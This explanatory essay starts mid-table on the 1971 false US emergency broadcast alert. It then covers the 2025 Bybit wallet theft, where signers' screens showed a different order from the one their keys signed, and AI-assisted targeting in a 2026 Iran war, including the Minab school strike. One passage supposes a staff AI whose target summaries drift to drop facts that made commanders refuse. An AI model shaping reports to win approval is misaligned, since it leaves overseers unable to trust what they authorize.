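| 9:36 | WGN's teletypes finish printing it |
| 9:38 | WGN's control room matches the code word |
| 9:40 | WGN checks the word again with the engineer at its transmitter |
| 9:44 | WGN begins broadcasting the emergency announcement |
| 9:46 | UPI tells its customers that the alert was an error, and WGN stops |
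| 9:50 | AP reports that the center used the wrong tape; the center cancels the alert without a code word |
| 9:59 | The center cancels again, with "hatefulness" |
| 10:13 | The center cancels with the correct word, "impish" |

WGN followed the rules and checked the message twice. Both checks compared it with the day's code word, which was genuine. They could have caught a forgery or a misreading, but repeating the comparison would never have revealed that the message came from the wrong tape.

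Accounts of the morning differ on several points. Television Digest (1971) blamed an operator at NORAD, the air-defense command in the same complex, but Broadcasting and the AP report identify the sender as a civilian at the Warning Center. Hoffbeck's figure of 18 minutes for the scare in North Dakota roughly matches the time to the first official cancellation, while the usual figure of 40 minutes is the time to the coded one. Blakemore (2017), in *For 40 Minutes in 1971, It Seemed the End Was Near*, counts six failed attempts to cancel. Williams, who goes through the messages one by one, reports two from the center, at 9:50 and 9:59. With the uncoded notices from the news agencies, one from UPI and two from AP, the total is five.

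According to Blakemore, the cancellations failed because the center's staff couldn't find the word "impish". Channel 44 had already gone off the air. Its staff believed the 9:50 messages and switched the transmitter back on, then realized that neither message contained the cancelling word. When the next cancellation arrived with "hatefulness", they began to suspect that an enemy had taken over the wires. Because the false alert had the right code word and the first cancellations didn't, a station that followed the procedure strictly would have stayed in emergency operation for another 23 minutes after the center first told it to stop. WGN correctly broke the procedure by stopping at 9:46 because of an uncoded notice from a news agency.

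The rule was meant to stop an enemy from calling off a genuine warning with an uncoded message. With a weapon, however, accepting a false cancellation delays a strike, while rejecting a true one may kill people by mistake. A designer could reasonably make a weapon easier to stop than to arm, though an enemy who learned how to stop it could then disable it.

### Why most stations stayed on the air

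The AP reported that about 2,500 stations received the alert and scores went off the air. Television Digest wrote that a large majority ignored the order and that many stations didn't know about it until the center had withdrawn it. According to Blakemore's subtitle, the alert interrupted every station in the country, but the reports from 1971 contradict this. Williams writes that fewer than 10 percent of stations went off the air and fewer than half checked the message, but gives no source. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, sent every station a questionnaire but left the Secretary of Defense to decide whether to publish the answers. The exact shares remain uncertain.

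The most common reason for doubt was the time. One New York executive told Broadcasting that the odds against a real emergency arriving exactly when the tests did "seemed astronomical". A rough calculation supports this. Television Digest reported that an operator had also loaded the real tape by mistake about ten years earlier, which makes two such errors in about 1,040 tests, or one in 520. If the chance of a Soviet attack was as high as 10 percent a year, and an attack could come at any moment, the chance of one starting in the ten minutes around a particular test was about one in 526,000. An alert at test time was therefore about a thousand times more likely to be an error than a real warning.

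While at the teletype, Williams thought of the objection that an enemy might attack during the test because everyone would assume the warning was a mistake. If any Soviet attack were sure to come during a test, the same 10 percent chance of attack would be spread over 104 tests a year, or one in 1,040 for each test. An error would then be only twice as likely as an attack, which is a poor reason to ignore a warning.

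Other stations looked for evidence elsewhere. The major Washington stations had a direct line to the White House, and nothing had come over it. Staff at WABC in New York had drawn up criteria for checking an alert, and they noticed that the ABC network wasn't sending emergency reports. At WNBC, the bells that should accompany a real alert hadn't rung. KFWB in Los Angeles began calling other sources, and its engineer tuned to the area's main emergency station, where he heard the retraction.

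In Congress, many people saw the stations' inaction as a second failure. Senator John Stennis, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said the tests had apparently become so routine that stations didn't give a possibly catastrophic message the attention it needed. But many observers told the trade press that the stations had prevented a panic by not obeying.

Whether the disobedience was a safeguard depends on what each station would have done if the alert had been real. The Washington stations would have seen a message on the White House line, so by checking it they could tell a real alert from a false one. Stations where nobody had read the teletype would have missed a real alert too, so their inaction was a defect that happened to do no harm. Stations that assumed a mistake because of the hour fall between these two cases, since they might have believed the same message on a Tuesday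 night.

People are also less likely to doubt a false alarm in a crisis than on a quiet Saturday, even though a false alarm in a crisis is far more dangerous. Executives at WOR in New York said they might have switched to emergency programming if the alert had come during something like the Cuban missile crisis.

Checking also takes time. The system had to work within five minutes, but WGN started its broadcast eight minutes after the teletype message ended, even though it checked with nobody outside the station. If every station had first called Washington, a real warning might have come too late for many people.

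### A receiver without doubts

A machine that only compared code words would have found the match at 9:33 and started the emergency announcement within seconds. UPI's correction came 13 minutes later, and the machine would have rejected it because it had no code word. The machine would also have rejected the cancellations of 9:50 and 9:59 and continued until 10:13. With such machines at all 2,500 stations, the whole audience would have heard the false alarm for 40 minutes.

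Part of the system already worked this way. When WGN briefly cut its signal and sent a tone, special receivers at other stations were supposed to switch themselves on. Engineers were also testing home radios that would sound an alarm even when turned off. In 2018 the National Weather Service sent out a routine test message that was clearly labeled as a test in its text but coded as a real tsunami warning. According to Williams, AccuWeather, a private forecasting company, passed it on to customers as real.

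Designers could give an automatic receiver more information than the code alone. WABC's criteria were already a written list, and a program could check whether the White House line was silent or whether the alert had arrived at test time. An AI system that follows the news could also consider, as WOR's executives did, that there was no crisis. But its designers would have to let it refuse an order with a valid code, and accept that it might refuse a genuine one.

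### The drawer and the telephone

The Warning Center's first fix was to put the real tape in a desk drawer, five feet from the transmitter. This made the same mistake less likely but didn't help a station that received a wrong message anyway. AP's desk in New York and UPI's in Chicago had been passing alerts along automatically. A week after the false alarm, the FCC made the more important change of requiring them to confirm each alert with other government sources first.

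A later checklist, *EBS Activation & Termination Procedures*, builds this check into the routine. It survives in the papers of Ron Nessen, President Ford's press secretary. An alert now went over a separate teletype network to the news agencies, the broadcast networks and the telephone company:

1. Before sending, the operator gets a reminder to check the tape.
2. While the teletype is printing the alert, the sending center telephones AP and UPI to confirm that it is valid.
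3. During a 60-second pause, the agencies pass the alert to the stations.

The procedure for ending an alert also required a code word and a telephone call. If the teletype or telephone network failed, the center would call each recipient on an ordinary line. Before reading out the alert, the caller would give a challenge word from another sealed list, and the person who answered would give the matching reply.

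The telephone call can catch an error that a longer code word can't, because the operator can say what he meant to send. Eberhart thought he was sending a test. If someone at AP had asked him whether the alert was real, he would probably have said no, and his answer would have contradicted the printed message. If an operator sends a wrong tape once in 520 tests and the call misses one wrong tape in a hundred, a false alert would get through about once in 52,000 tests, assuming the two failures are independent. But the call would be nearly worthless if the operator read his answer off the tape without thinking.

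A telephone check also has to establish that the message is valid, as well as that it arrived. The U.S. Army Interagency Communications Agency's *Emergency Broadcast System Procedures* (1975) includes report forms for tests, with a line for the time when AP and UPI confirmed by voice that they had received the message. Receipt is easier to confirm than validity, and on 20 February 1971 every station with a working teletype could truthfully have confirmed that it had received the false alarm.

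The new procedures also moved the tests to random times. The center's weekly test no longer went directly to the stations, and the agencies ran their own tests with the stations at most twice a month. An enemy could no longer plan an attack around a known test time, but the random timing also removed the clue that had made so many stations suspicious in 1971.

A call to the sender would not have prevented the false missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018. An employee of the state's emergency management agency sent a text message warning that a ballistic missile was incoming and that this was not a drill. By Williams's account, the employee had heard a recorded message during a shift change and caught the words "this is not a drill", but missed the word "exercise" at its beginning and end. Unlike Eberhart, who sent a message he didn't mean, the employee believed the alert and would have said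 it was real if a colleague had telephoned to ask. To catch that kind of error, the second channel has to lead to someone with separate evidence, such as a military officer who can see whether the radars have detected a launch.

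## The Bybit theft of 2025: genuine signatures on a transaction the signers did not see

On 21 February 2025, thieves emptied a wallet belonging to Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, with an order that carried genuine signatures from three of the company's own key holders. The thieves had arranged for the signers' screens to display one order while their keys signed another, whereas in the false alarm of 1971 a clerk sent the wrong message by accident.

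The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion, while CertiK, a security company, estimates $1.46 billion. The theft was the largest in cryptocurrency on record until October 2026, when another exchange lost an estimated $6.3 billion, according to Dent's *Binance hacked for an estimated $6.3 billion in record crypto theft* (2026).

### Several keys for one vault

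A cryptocurrency exchange keeps some of its customers' deposits in wallets connected to the internet, for daily withdrawals, and the rest in "cold" wallets whose keys stay offline. The software company Curvegrid (2025) explains that Bybit's cold wallet was a multi-signature wallet, a program on the Ethereum network's public ledger that pays out only if at least M of N key holders approve the same order.

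The owner chooses the two numbers to balance the risk of theft against the risk of loss. A wallet that needs M of N signatures stays safe if thieves steal M − 1 keys and usable if the owners lose N − M keys. A two-of-three wallet still works safely after one theft or one loss. Bybit required three signatures, so no executive could move the money alone. This arrangement extends the two-person rule of a missile crew to any number of people, and the wallet's program counts the signatures.

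The signers read and proposed transactions on a web page run by Safe, which supplies free wallet software. They kept their private keys in hardware wallets, small devices with their own screens that sign transactions without giving the key to the computer.

### The evening of 21 February

Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, and two other executives had to approve a routine transfer of ether, Ethereum's currency, out of the cold wallet, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a syndicated New York Times story. Zhou, who was at home in Singapore, signed last. Half an hour later, the chief financial officer phoned to tell him that all the ether was gone.

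The attackers had started with Bybit's supplier. They took over the laptop of a Safe developer, as Safe disclosed in findings reported in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), and used that access to alter the web page. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what happened next for the security firm NCC Group:

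1. A Bybit signer opened the order on Safe's page, which displayed an ordinary transfer.
2. When the signer went to sign, the page sent a different order to the hardware wallet.
3. The signer approved it, and the device computed a genuine signature on the different order.
4. The page put the original order back beside the signature, so the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer.
5. Once there were three signatures, the thieves submitted the order to the ledger themselves. The wallet's program accepts a properly signed order from anyone.

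The altered page worked normally for everyone except Bybit, so another customer testing it would have found nothing wrong. Sikder (2025) reports in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that the attackers removed their changes two minutes after the theft, but that a copy survived in browser files.

The accounts mostly agree on what the display showed. Bybit's first statement, quoted in Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025), described a "masked" interface that showed the correct address. The accounts differed at first on where the deception took place. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had broken into the signers' devices. Later forensic work contradicts this. DL News quotes a report by the security firm Sygnia that traced the malicious code to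 Safe's infrastructure and found no compromise of Bybit's.

### What the keys signed

The table compares Bybit's usual transfer with the order that the three keys signed, based on the analysis by Rivas and colleagues.

| Field | Usual transfer | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Bybit's everyday wallet | A program written by the thieves |
| Amount of ether | The sum to move | 0 |
| Attached instruction | None | "transfer", followed by an address and a zero |
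| Type of operation | 0 | 1 |

The signed order was type 1, which made the wallet run the thieves' program as if it were part of the wallet. The thieves had named the program's instruction "transfer" and given it the same form as the standard command for sending tokens, but instead of moving money, it overwrote the entry in the wallet's memory that determines which program controls the wallet. From then on, the thieves' program controlled the wallet and didn't require three signatures. The thieves withdrew about 401,000 ether and 113,000 tokens tied to ether.

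The cryptography worked throughout. The attackers did not have to steal a key or forge a signature, and the wallet's program correctly verified that three authorized keys had signed the order it received. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation stated that outside investigators found no weakness in that program. The failure was that the data on the signers' screens did not match the data their keys signed. In Abadi's notation, "K speaks for A" was true of all three keys, so the wallet could properly conclude "A says s", even though the signers meant to approve a different s.

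In its press release of 27 February, Bybit (2025) wrote that the attackers had been able to "totally deceive signers" and that Bybit "is and remains 100% secure". The second claim is true only if "secure" refers just to Bybit's own computers. The executives' approval depended on a page that Bybit didn't control, and Zhou told the Times that he should have paid more attention to this area. According to CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*, Bybit kept using Safe despite knowing that the software was incompatible with another of its security services.

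The three approvals also failed for the same reason, since all three signers read the order on the same web page. If Bybit had required five signatures, the attackers would probably have obtained all five. Adding a signer helps against a stolen key, but it helps against a false display only if that signer reads the order some other way.

Anyone who had checked the first signature against the order on the screen would have found evidence of the fraud, because a signature on one order fails when checked against another. Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's server accepted the mismatched signature and order, and they report that Safe has since added a check that rejects such pairs. The check has to run on a machine the attackers don't control, because an altered page could falsely display "signature valid".

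### What you see is what you sign

Bybit's procedure lacked a property that cryptographers call "what you see is what you sign". The phrase was in use by 1998, when governments were starting to give digital signatures legal force and the question was whether a signature showed that a person had agreed to a document.

Schneier (2000), in *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures*, argued that a valid signature does not prove intent to sign. Schneier, a security expert, had signed thousands of electronic documents without ever doing the cryptographic calculation: "I am not signing anything; my computer is." Schneier wrote that it is a small step to assume from a valid signature that the owner entered the key, but a much larger one to assume that the owner intended to sign that document. Like Roe, Schneier argued that protecting the key was not enough, and proposed a trusted hand-held computer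 on which the signer can read the document and sign it.

Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the slogan "intrinsically wrong", because nobody ever sees what they sign. The key signs a string of bits, and the person sees one of many possible renderings of those bits. They replace the slogan with two requirements. The display and the signing device must receive exactly the same bits, and the signer's rendering must mean the same as the recipient's. If *doc* is the string of bits, F_S the processing that produces the signer's view, and F_V the processing that produces the recipient's view, the second requirement is

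> F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

where ≡ stands for "has the same meaning as". The two views needn't look alike. A blurry fax of an order is still the same order if the recipient can read all of it.

Bybit's procedure failed the first requirement when the page displayed one string of bits and sent the hardware wallet another. The second requirement would have been hard to meet even with an honest page. The recipient was a program, so the order's meaning was whatever the program would do on receiving it. A signer who read "transfer" on the device would have understood the order to mean something quite different.

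### Why the small screen did not help

Zhou already had roughly the device that Schneier recommended. According to CertiK's summary of his account, he checked the web address and the order on Safe's page but didn't verify the data on his Ledger hardware wallet before signing. CertiK treats this as neglect. It was a lapse, but reading the wallet's small screen might not have prevented the theft.

Some hardware wallets can't display this kind of order, so the owner has to approve it without being able to read it, which the industry calls blind signing. Better devices support a standard that divides the order into labeled fields, but the attached instruction in the fraudulent order would still have appeared as a string of 136 letters and digits. To translate it, the device would need information showing that the field contains another order and what the program receiving that order does with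 each part. The standard doesn't provide this information for orders nested inside other orders, and anyone can add a new program to the ledger at any time.

An expert reading the fields could have noticed the 1 in place of a 0, or the amount of zero. But Bybit had signed a similar type 1 order on 14 January for a legitimate transfer of tokens, so a 1 was not by itself a sign of fraud. Rivas and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to sign blind. Their advice is more realistic than CertiK's advice to review the data carefully, because it doesn't rely on three executives decoding a string of characters during a routine transfer.

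Rivas and colleagues also suggest a simpler wallet. Bybit mostly needed to send currency and tokens, but Safe's program could carry out almost any instruction that its owners signed. A wallet that could only make transfers would have had few kinds of order to display and no instruction for replacing its own program. A small screen can show "send 30,000 ether to the everyday wallet" in full because the order contains only an amount and a destination.

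### Remedies since the theft

Bybit had finished nine security audits within a month and introduced more than 50 measures, according to its article *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025). It now requires security experts to supervise the whole approval process. It also keeps its keys in tamper-resistant hardware and divides the work of signing among several computers. The hardware and divided signing make keys harder to steal, but the thieves hadn't needed to steal any. The supervision addresses the problem more directly, provided the experts don't read the transaction on the same screen as the signers.

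Safe added outside verification of transactions, according to CoinGape's *Safe Confirms Full Infrastructure Reset After February Bybit Hack*. CertiK recommends that customers make a similar check on a separate device, which reads the order and produces a short code for the signer to compare with the hardware wallet's screen. It also recommends simulating an order before signing it, but simulation can fail. In October 2024, attackers took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending business, in much the same way as in the Bybit theft, and CertiK reports that neither manual review nor simulation revealed the deception. A simulation predicts only the result of the order it receives, so it doesn't help if it receives the harmless order shown on the screen instead of the one being signed.

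Another option is a program that compares each order with a fixed policy, such as a list of permitted recipients and operations. Rivas and colleagues think such a check might have prevented the theft. It could have rejected the order because the recipient wasn't on the list, without analyzing the thieves' program. A policy check is a precursor to signed scope, in which the signature covers limits that the machine then enforces.

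The most ambitious remedy is a common format for readable orders. In *Clear Signing*, Bruikman (2026) announced the format for the Ethereum Foundation in May 2026 and named the Bybit theft as a reason for it. Developers describe what each instruction in their program does, and a public registry stores the descriptions. Independent reviewers vouch for descriptions, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. The signing device can then display a sentence instead of a string of characters.

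The description accompanies the transaction but isn't part of it. Ledger, which started the project, emphasizes that Clear Signing only adds a display layer and never changes the transaction. This lets the format work with existing programs, but the signer has to trust whoever wrote and reviewed the description. That is still an improvement on the page Bybit's signers relied on, because reviewers can examine a public description in advance, whereas the attackers altered the page for one customer for a short time.

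Clear Signing might not have stopped the theft. The thieves put their programs on the ledger only three days beforehand, so trusted reviewers probably would not have approved a description of them. Without one, the device would have had no sentence to display. If it had then refused to sign, the theft would have failed, but if it had shown raw data instead, the signers might have approved the order as before. The benefit therefore depends on whether wallets reject orders that lack an approved description, even though some of those orders will be legitimate and urgent.

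There is little evidence yet of how well readable signing works in practice. Ledger introduced it in 2023, two years before Zhou approved the fraudulent order on a Ledger device, so having a format available is not enough. Coin Insider's *Ethereum Foundation Launches “Clear Signing” Standard to Replace Unreadable Transaction Approvals* notes that wallet makers have no deadline for adopting the common version. Hacken's *Bybit Hack Investigation* counts 67 incidents and $764 million in losses in the second quarter of 2026, with 88 percent of the losses coming from operational failures. Hacken sells security services, and "operational" covers much more than misleading displays, so the figure can't show whether readable signing helps. It does suggest that attackers still find it easier to bypass the code than to exploit flaws in it.

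Two thefts that came to light in October 2026 involve problems that a better display can't fix. White's *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* describes devices from a reseller in Southeast Asia. Researchers who opened some of them found an added chip and antenna that captured the owner's secret and sent it to the thieves over the mobile network. A signing device is only trustworthy if nobody has tampered with it on its way to the owner. The blog Onchain Diary examined the public ledger and reported in *Binance Hack* that the orders that drained Binance's wallets also carried valid signatures. EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) reported that Binance still hadn't established how the breach unfolded two days after the theft. A stolen key, a dishonest employee and a deceived signer can all leave the same valid signature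 on the ledger.

### The summary on a commander's screen

A staff system that writes the summary a commander reads before approving a strike plays the same role as Safe's page. The commander might read "early-warning radar, isolated site" and approve, after which a device signs a weapon number, a pair of coordinates and a deadline. The commander could no more recognize a radar station from the coordinates than Zhou could recognize a takeover from 136 characters.

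The summary and the order can differ even without an intruder. The software might take the description from one version of the target folder and the coordinates from another. The summaries could also drift if the system learns which ones commanders approve. In spring it might write "substation, also supplies a town", which the commander often refuses, and by autumn only "substation". The coordinates would be correct and the summary true, but it would leave out the fact that used to change the commander's decision.

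This would be harder to investigate than the Bybit theft, where Sygnia found code that didn't belong on Safe's page. A drifting staff system may be running exactly the software the armed forces installed, so investigators would have to compare many of its summaries with the files behind them. Testing could also miss the problem if the system summarizes ordinary targets well and rare, difficult cases poorly.

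Some of the remedies also apply to signed orders. A separate device, with software from another supplier, could read the coordinates from the signed order and plot them on a map. That would reveal a mix-up between two target folders, and it might reveal the missing town if the map showed what the substation supplies. Standard order forms with a few fixed fields would be easier to display accurately than free text. But if the second device took its map labels from the same target database, it would repeat the database's mistakes.

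Bybit's signers also had an advantage that a commander may lack, because they knew before they opened the page that they wanted to move ether to another of their own wallets. They could have compared an accurate display with that intention. A commander often first learns of a target from the summary. If the summary is wrong, the commander can sincerely intend to strike the wrong thing, and signing exactly what the screen shows will authorize that strike.

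Errors with money are also easier to repair. A rival exchange lent Bybit 40,000 ether without interest or collateral, and Bybit paid every customer who wanted to withdraw.

The biggest difference between Bybit's order and a strike order is what each refers to. Everything that determined the effect of Bybit's order was on the ledger, so a program given the real order could have computed its exact effect before anyone signed. A strike order refers to a place, which can change while the order stays the same, so even a perfectly accurate display of the order can't show the commander whether a radar is still there.

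## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The building had once been part of the naval base beside it, and American target data still listed it as military years after it became a school. Nothing public suggests that anyone forged or altered the order. AI systems had helped prepare that day's targets, so the strike is a good test of what a code lock could add to a chain of command that already relies on software.

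### What the software did

The Maven Smart System is a targeting platform that the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. It combines satellite and drone images with other intelligence, recommends targets, and can suggest how much force to use given the people and aircraft available, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. Planners build a strike plan by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

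Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ran inside Maven, but accounts of its role differ. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used Claude to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts could be true if a point of interest becomes a target only when an officer adds coordinates and a file. It is unclear how much thinking the officer still does at that stage.

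The Pentagon had announced in February that it would phase out Claude because Anthropic refused to allow its use in autonomous weapons and surveillance. The decision did not reduce the role of language models. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

In June, Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on a tool built from software agents, programs that carry out a series of steps without a person starting each one. Maven had sped up the work of people looking for targets. An agent could also do the looking, and might then determine when to present a target and which supporting reasons to include. The "within seconds" speed is a goal, and Tucker notes continuing concerns about how to govern such agents.

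Parts of Palantir's platform can also connect sensor to weapon automatically once a person approves a target, according to Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*. In trials, a soldier used a phone or tablet to approve targeting information and pass it on.

| Function | Position of the AI system | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding points of interest, ranking targets, suggesting weapons | Drafts | Officers create coordinates, check the data and approve |
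| Offering new targets within seconds | Drafts, and also requests if it can raise a target unprompted | A commander chooses |
| Connecting an approved target to a weapon | Relays | An operator approves |
| Issuing the authorization itself | Holds the key | No public account describes an AI system doing this |

Officials and Palantir say that people make the final decision. A Palantir executive quoted by MyJoyOnline said there was "always a human in the loop", and President Trump told Time magazine in April that he wouldn't let AI make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026).

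If engineers added a code lock to the arrangement that Rozouvan describes, the platform could either relay the soldier's approval or hold the key itself. The soldier couldn't tell which, because the button press would be the same. If the key were in the soldier's tablet, which signed a specific target when the soldier approved it, the platform would only relay the signature. But if the platform held the key and signed whenever an entry in its database read "approved", a fault that changed an entry to "approved" would produce a valid code without anyone's approval.

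### The strike on the school

According to witness accounts collected by the casualty-monitoring group Airwars (2026), the first missile hit between 11:16 and 11:20 that morning. A teacher who survived said the second came less than a minute later. The school had begun sending its pupils home because of the war, but many parents heard this half an hour or less before the strike. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff moved a group of children to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area.

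Airwars identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April the Minab prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Iranian officials had earlier given figures as high as 175, which still appear in many articles.

The New York Times reported that the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. Most accounts describe two missiles, though Iran's education ministry spoke of three attacks. The damage looked like that of a precision strike, and other strikes hit the naval base at about the same time, so the missiles evidently hit the location their operators had selected.

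### Ten years of changes

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to Air Force Times, and had its own website. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that a fence built between 2013 and 2016 separated the school from the base. They also show that the nearby watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink.

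An American analyst reportedly spotted the changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, so the correction never reached the people who prepared targets. This account comes from a Bloomberg investigation, as summarized in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article.

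The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) gave Central Command data that still labeled the building a military target. People who had heard the preliminary findings told The New York Times that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from that data. Investigators didn't yet know whether the agency had newer information elsewhere.

The public accounts don't identify who approved the target. Under the targeting doctrine, the joint force commander approves targets. That was presumably Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, or someone acting for him. Many officers would have shared the duty to verify the data. President Trump ordered the campaign to begin, but an order on that scale contains little about any single building. Several people must have agreed to strike that address, though probably nobody in the chain intended to strike a school.

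### An unpublished inquiry

By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the formal investigation was to include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried it out. In May, Cooper told a House committee that the investigation was "coming to the end" and promised an unclassified version, according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

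That version has not appeared. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to expect no release before the midterm elections on 3 November, although the report had been nearly finished for months. Crust News, another partisan outlet, relays the story in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon still hadn't released the findings on 26 November.

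As of early July, nobody had ordered the military's usual review of the Minab strike, sources told CNN in a report carried by Egypt Independent. After a notable strike, analysts almost always review all the imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the mission.

### How much of the error was AI's

It is well established that American forces used Maven heavily that day, that an American missile hit the school, and that the target data was old. No published finding shows that Maven or Claude put the school on the target list. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether either system had done so. Investigators had looked into whether AI models or other software were to blame, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a common kind of wartime human error was more likely.

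Their explanation has a good precedent. In 1999 the CIA, working from old maps, identified a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the bombing killed three people. That mistake did not involve a language model. The wrong label at Minab also appears to have been out of date, left over from the building's earlier use.

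Critics make a different argument, which the Belgrade case doesn't answer. According to Erfan's summary, officials involved in the unreleased inquiry told Bloomberg that too much reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. The newsletter's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes further than that account. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it gave no such warning about Minab. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Palantir later added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

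CNN's sources described almost the opposite failure. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, which officials had ignored for "expediency". Perhaps the warnings came from a different program, or Maven warned about the age of files in general but didn't detect what was wrong with this one. If the software gave a warning, preventing another such strike requires making people act on it, but if people were waiting for a warning the software had no function to give, they first needed to know what it checked.

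On the evidence so far, AI probably wasn't the source of the target, but it may well have let a bad record pass through the headquarters faster and with fewer people looking at it. Lawfare puts more blame on the loss of earlier safeguards, noting that the Pentagon had once hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm. By the end of 2025, the Pentagon's main center for reducing civilian harm had gone from 40 staff to nine, according to The Intercept (2026). But current and former staff told ProPublica it was impossible to know whether a stronger prevention team would have avoided civilian deaths.

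### Adding a lock to the Tomahawk

Suppose that every Tomahawk had carried a code lock that worked perfectly, and that a person at Central Command held the key. The morning would probably have gone like this:

1. The ship's crew receives an order to strike a set of coordinates in Minab. The order is genuine.
2. The crew asks headquarters for a code.
3. The key holder looks up the target and finds it on the approved list, with a DIA label marking it as military.
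4. The key holder issues a code, and the missile arms.
5. The missile hits the school.

A longer code would not have helped, because nobody was trying to guess it, and neither would signed coordinates, because the coordinates were wrong before they left headquarters. A second key holder reading the same file would not have helped much either. According to Semafor, the people who reviewed the target had little reason to doubt it without comparing new satellite photos with old ones. The label, the coordinates and any approval based on them all depended on one record, which makes this a common-cause failure.

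A lock could have changed the outcome by accident, by delaying the strike. Parents were already on their way to collect their children, so an hour's wait for a code might have left the school nearly empty. But a delay could just as easily move another strike to a worse time, and no one would design a lock to cause delays.

An arming lock is more useful when the key holder has other evidence. If the key holder had to open a current satellite image before issuing a code, they might have seen the painted sports field and stopped the strike. The image would have supplied the evidence, and the lock would have kept the crew from going ahead without that check. This would have been valuable if CNN's sources are right that officials bypassed the warnings, because a person in a hurry can dismiss a warning but can't arm a locked missile without a code.

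### Three checks that might have caught it

The table sets out what three simpler checks would have compared at Minab.

| Check | Comparison | Evidence available before the strike | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age limit on target data | Date of the last real verification against today's date | Images from 2018 already showed a school, so the label had been wrong for at least seven years | Someone overrides it, or renews the date without looking |
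| Protected-site list | Target coordinates against known schools, hospitals and similar places | The school's website and the analyst's note from 2019 | Nobody has added the site to the list |
| Fresh look | A current image against the target file | Walls, separate entrances, playground markings | The building looks the same from above as a military one |

An age limit on target data would have been the easiest check to add. A similar procedure already existed. The New York Times reported that intelligence officers are expected to update older DIA data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. An age limit would flag that someone should look at a building again, but it wouldn't identify what the building is.

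A list of protected sites gives a more specific answer, but only if information reaches it, and the analyst's note shows how that can fail to happen. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person for review. This would add a source outside the military's own databases. But military buildings in cities often stand near schools, so the check might flag a great many targets there and give the reviewer another queue to work through.

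The fresh look is the strongest of these checks because it can reveal a change that nobody has recorded. It also takes the most time, especially when an analyst has to find a recent image and compare it closely with an old one. A sensible headquarters would therefore start with the targets whose files are oldest, and by that rule Minab should have been among the first.

A lock could enforce the rule if the key holder's software computed a code for an old target only when a recent review was on file. But the code would prove only that someone had recorded a review. An officer with hundreds of targets waiting could record one without opening the image, and a commander could order staff to turn the requirement off for the first day of a war.

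### Eighty-six seconds per target

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Over 38 days they struck 13,000, or about one every four minutes. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, saying that Maven helped make that total possible. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven that puts the program's capacity at 5,000 targets in a single day.

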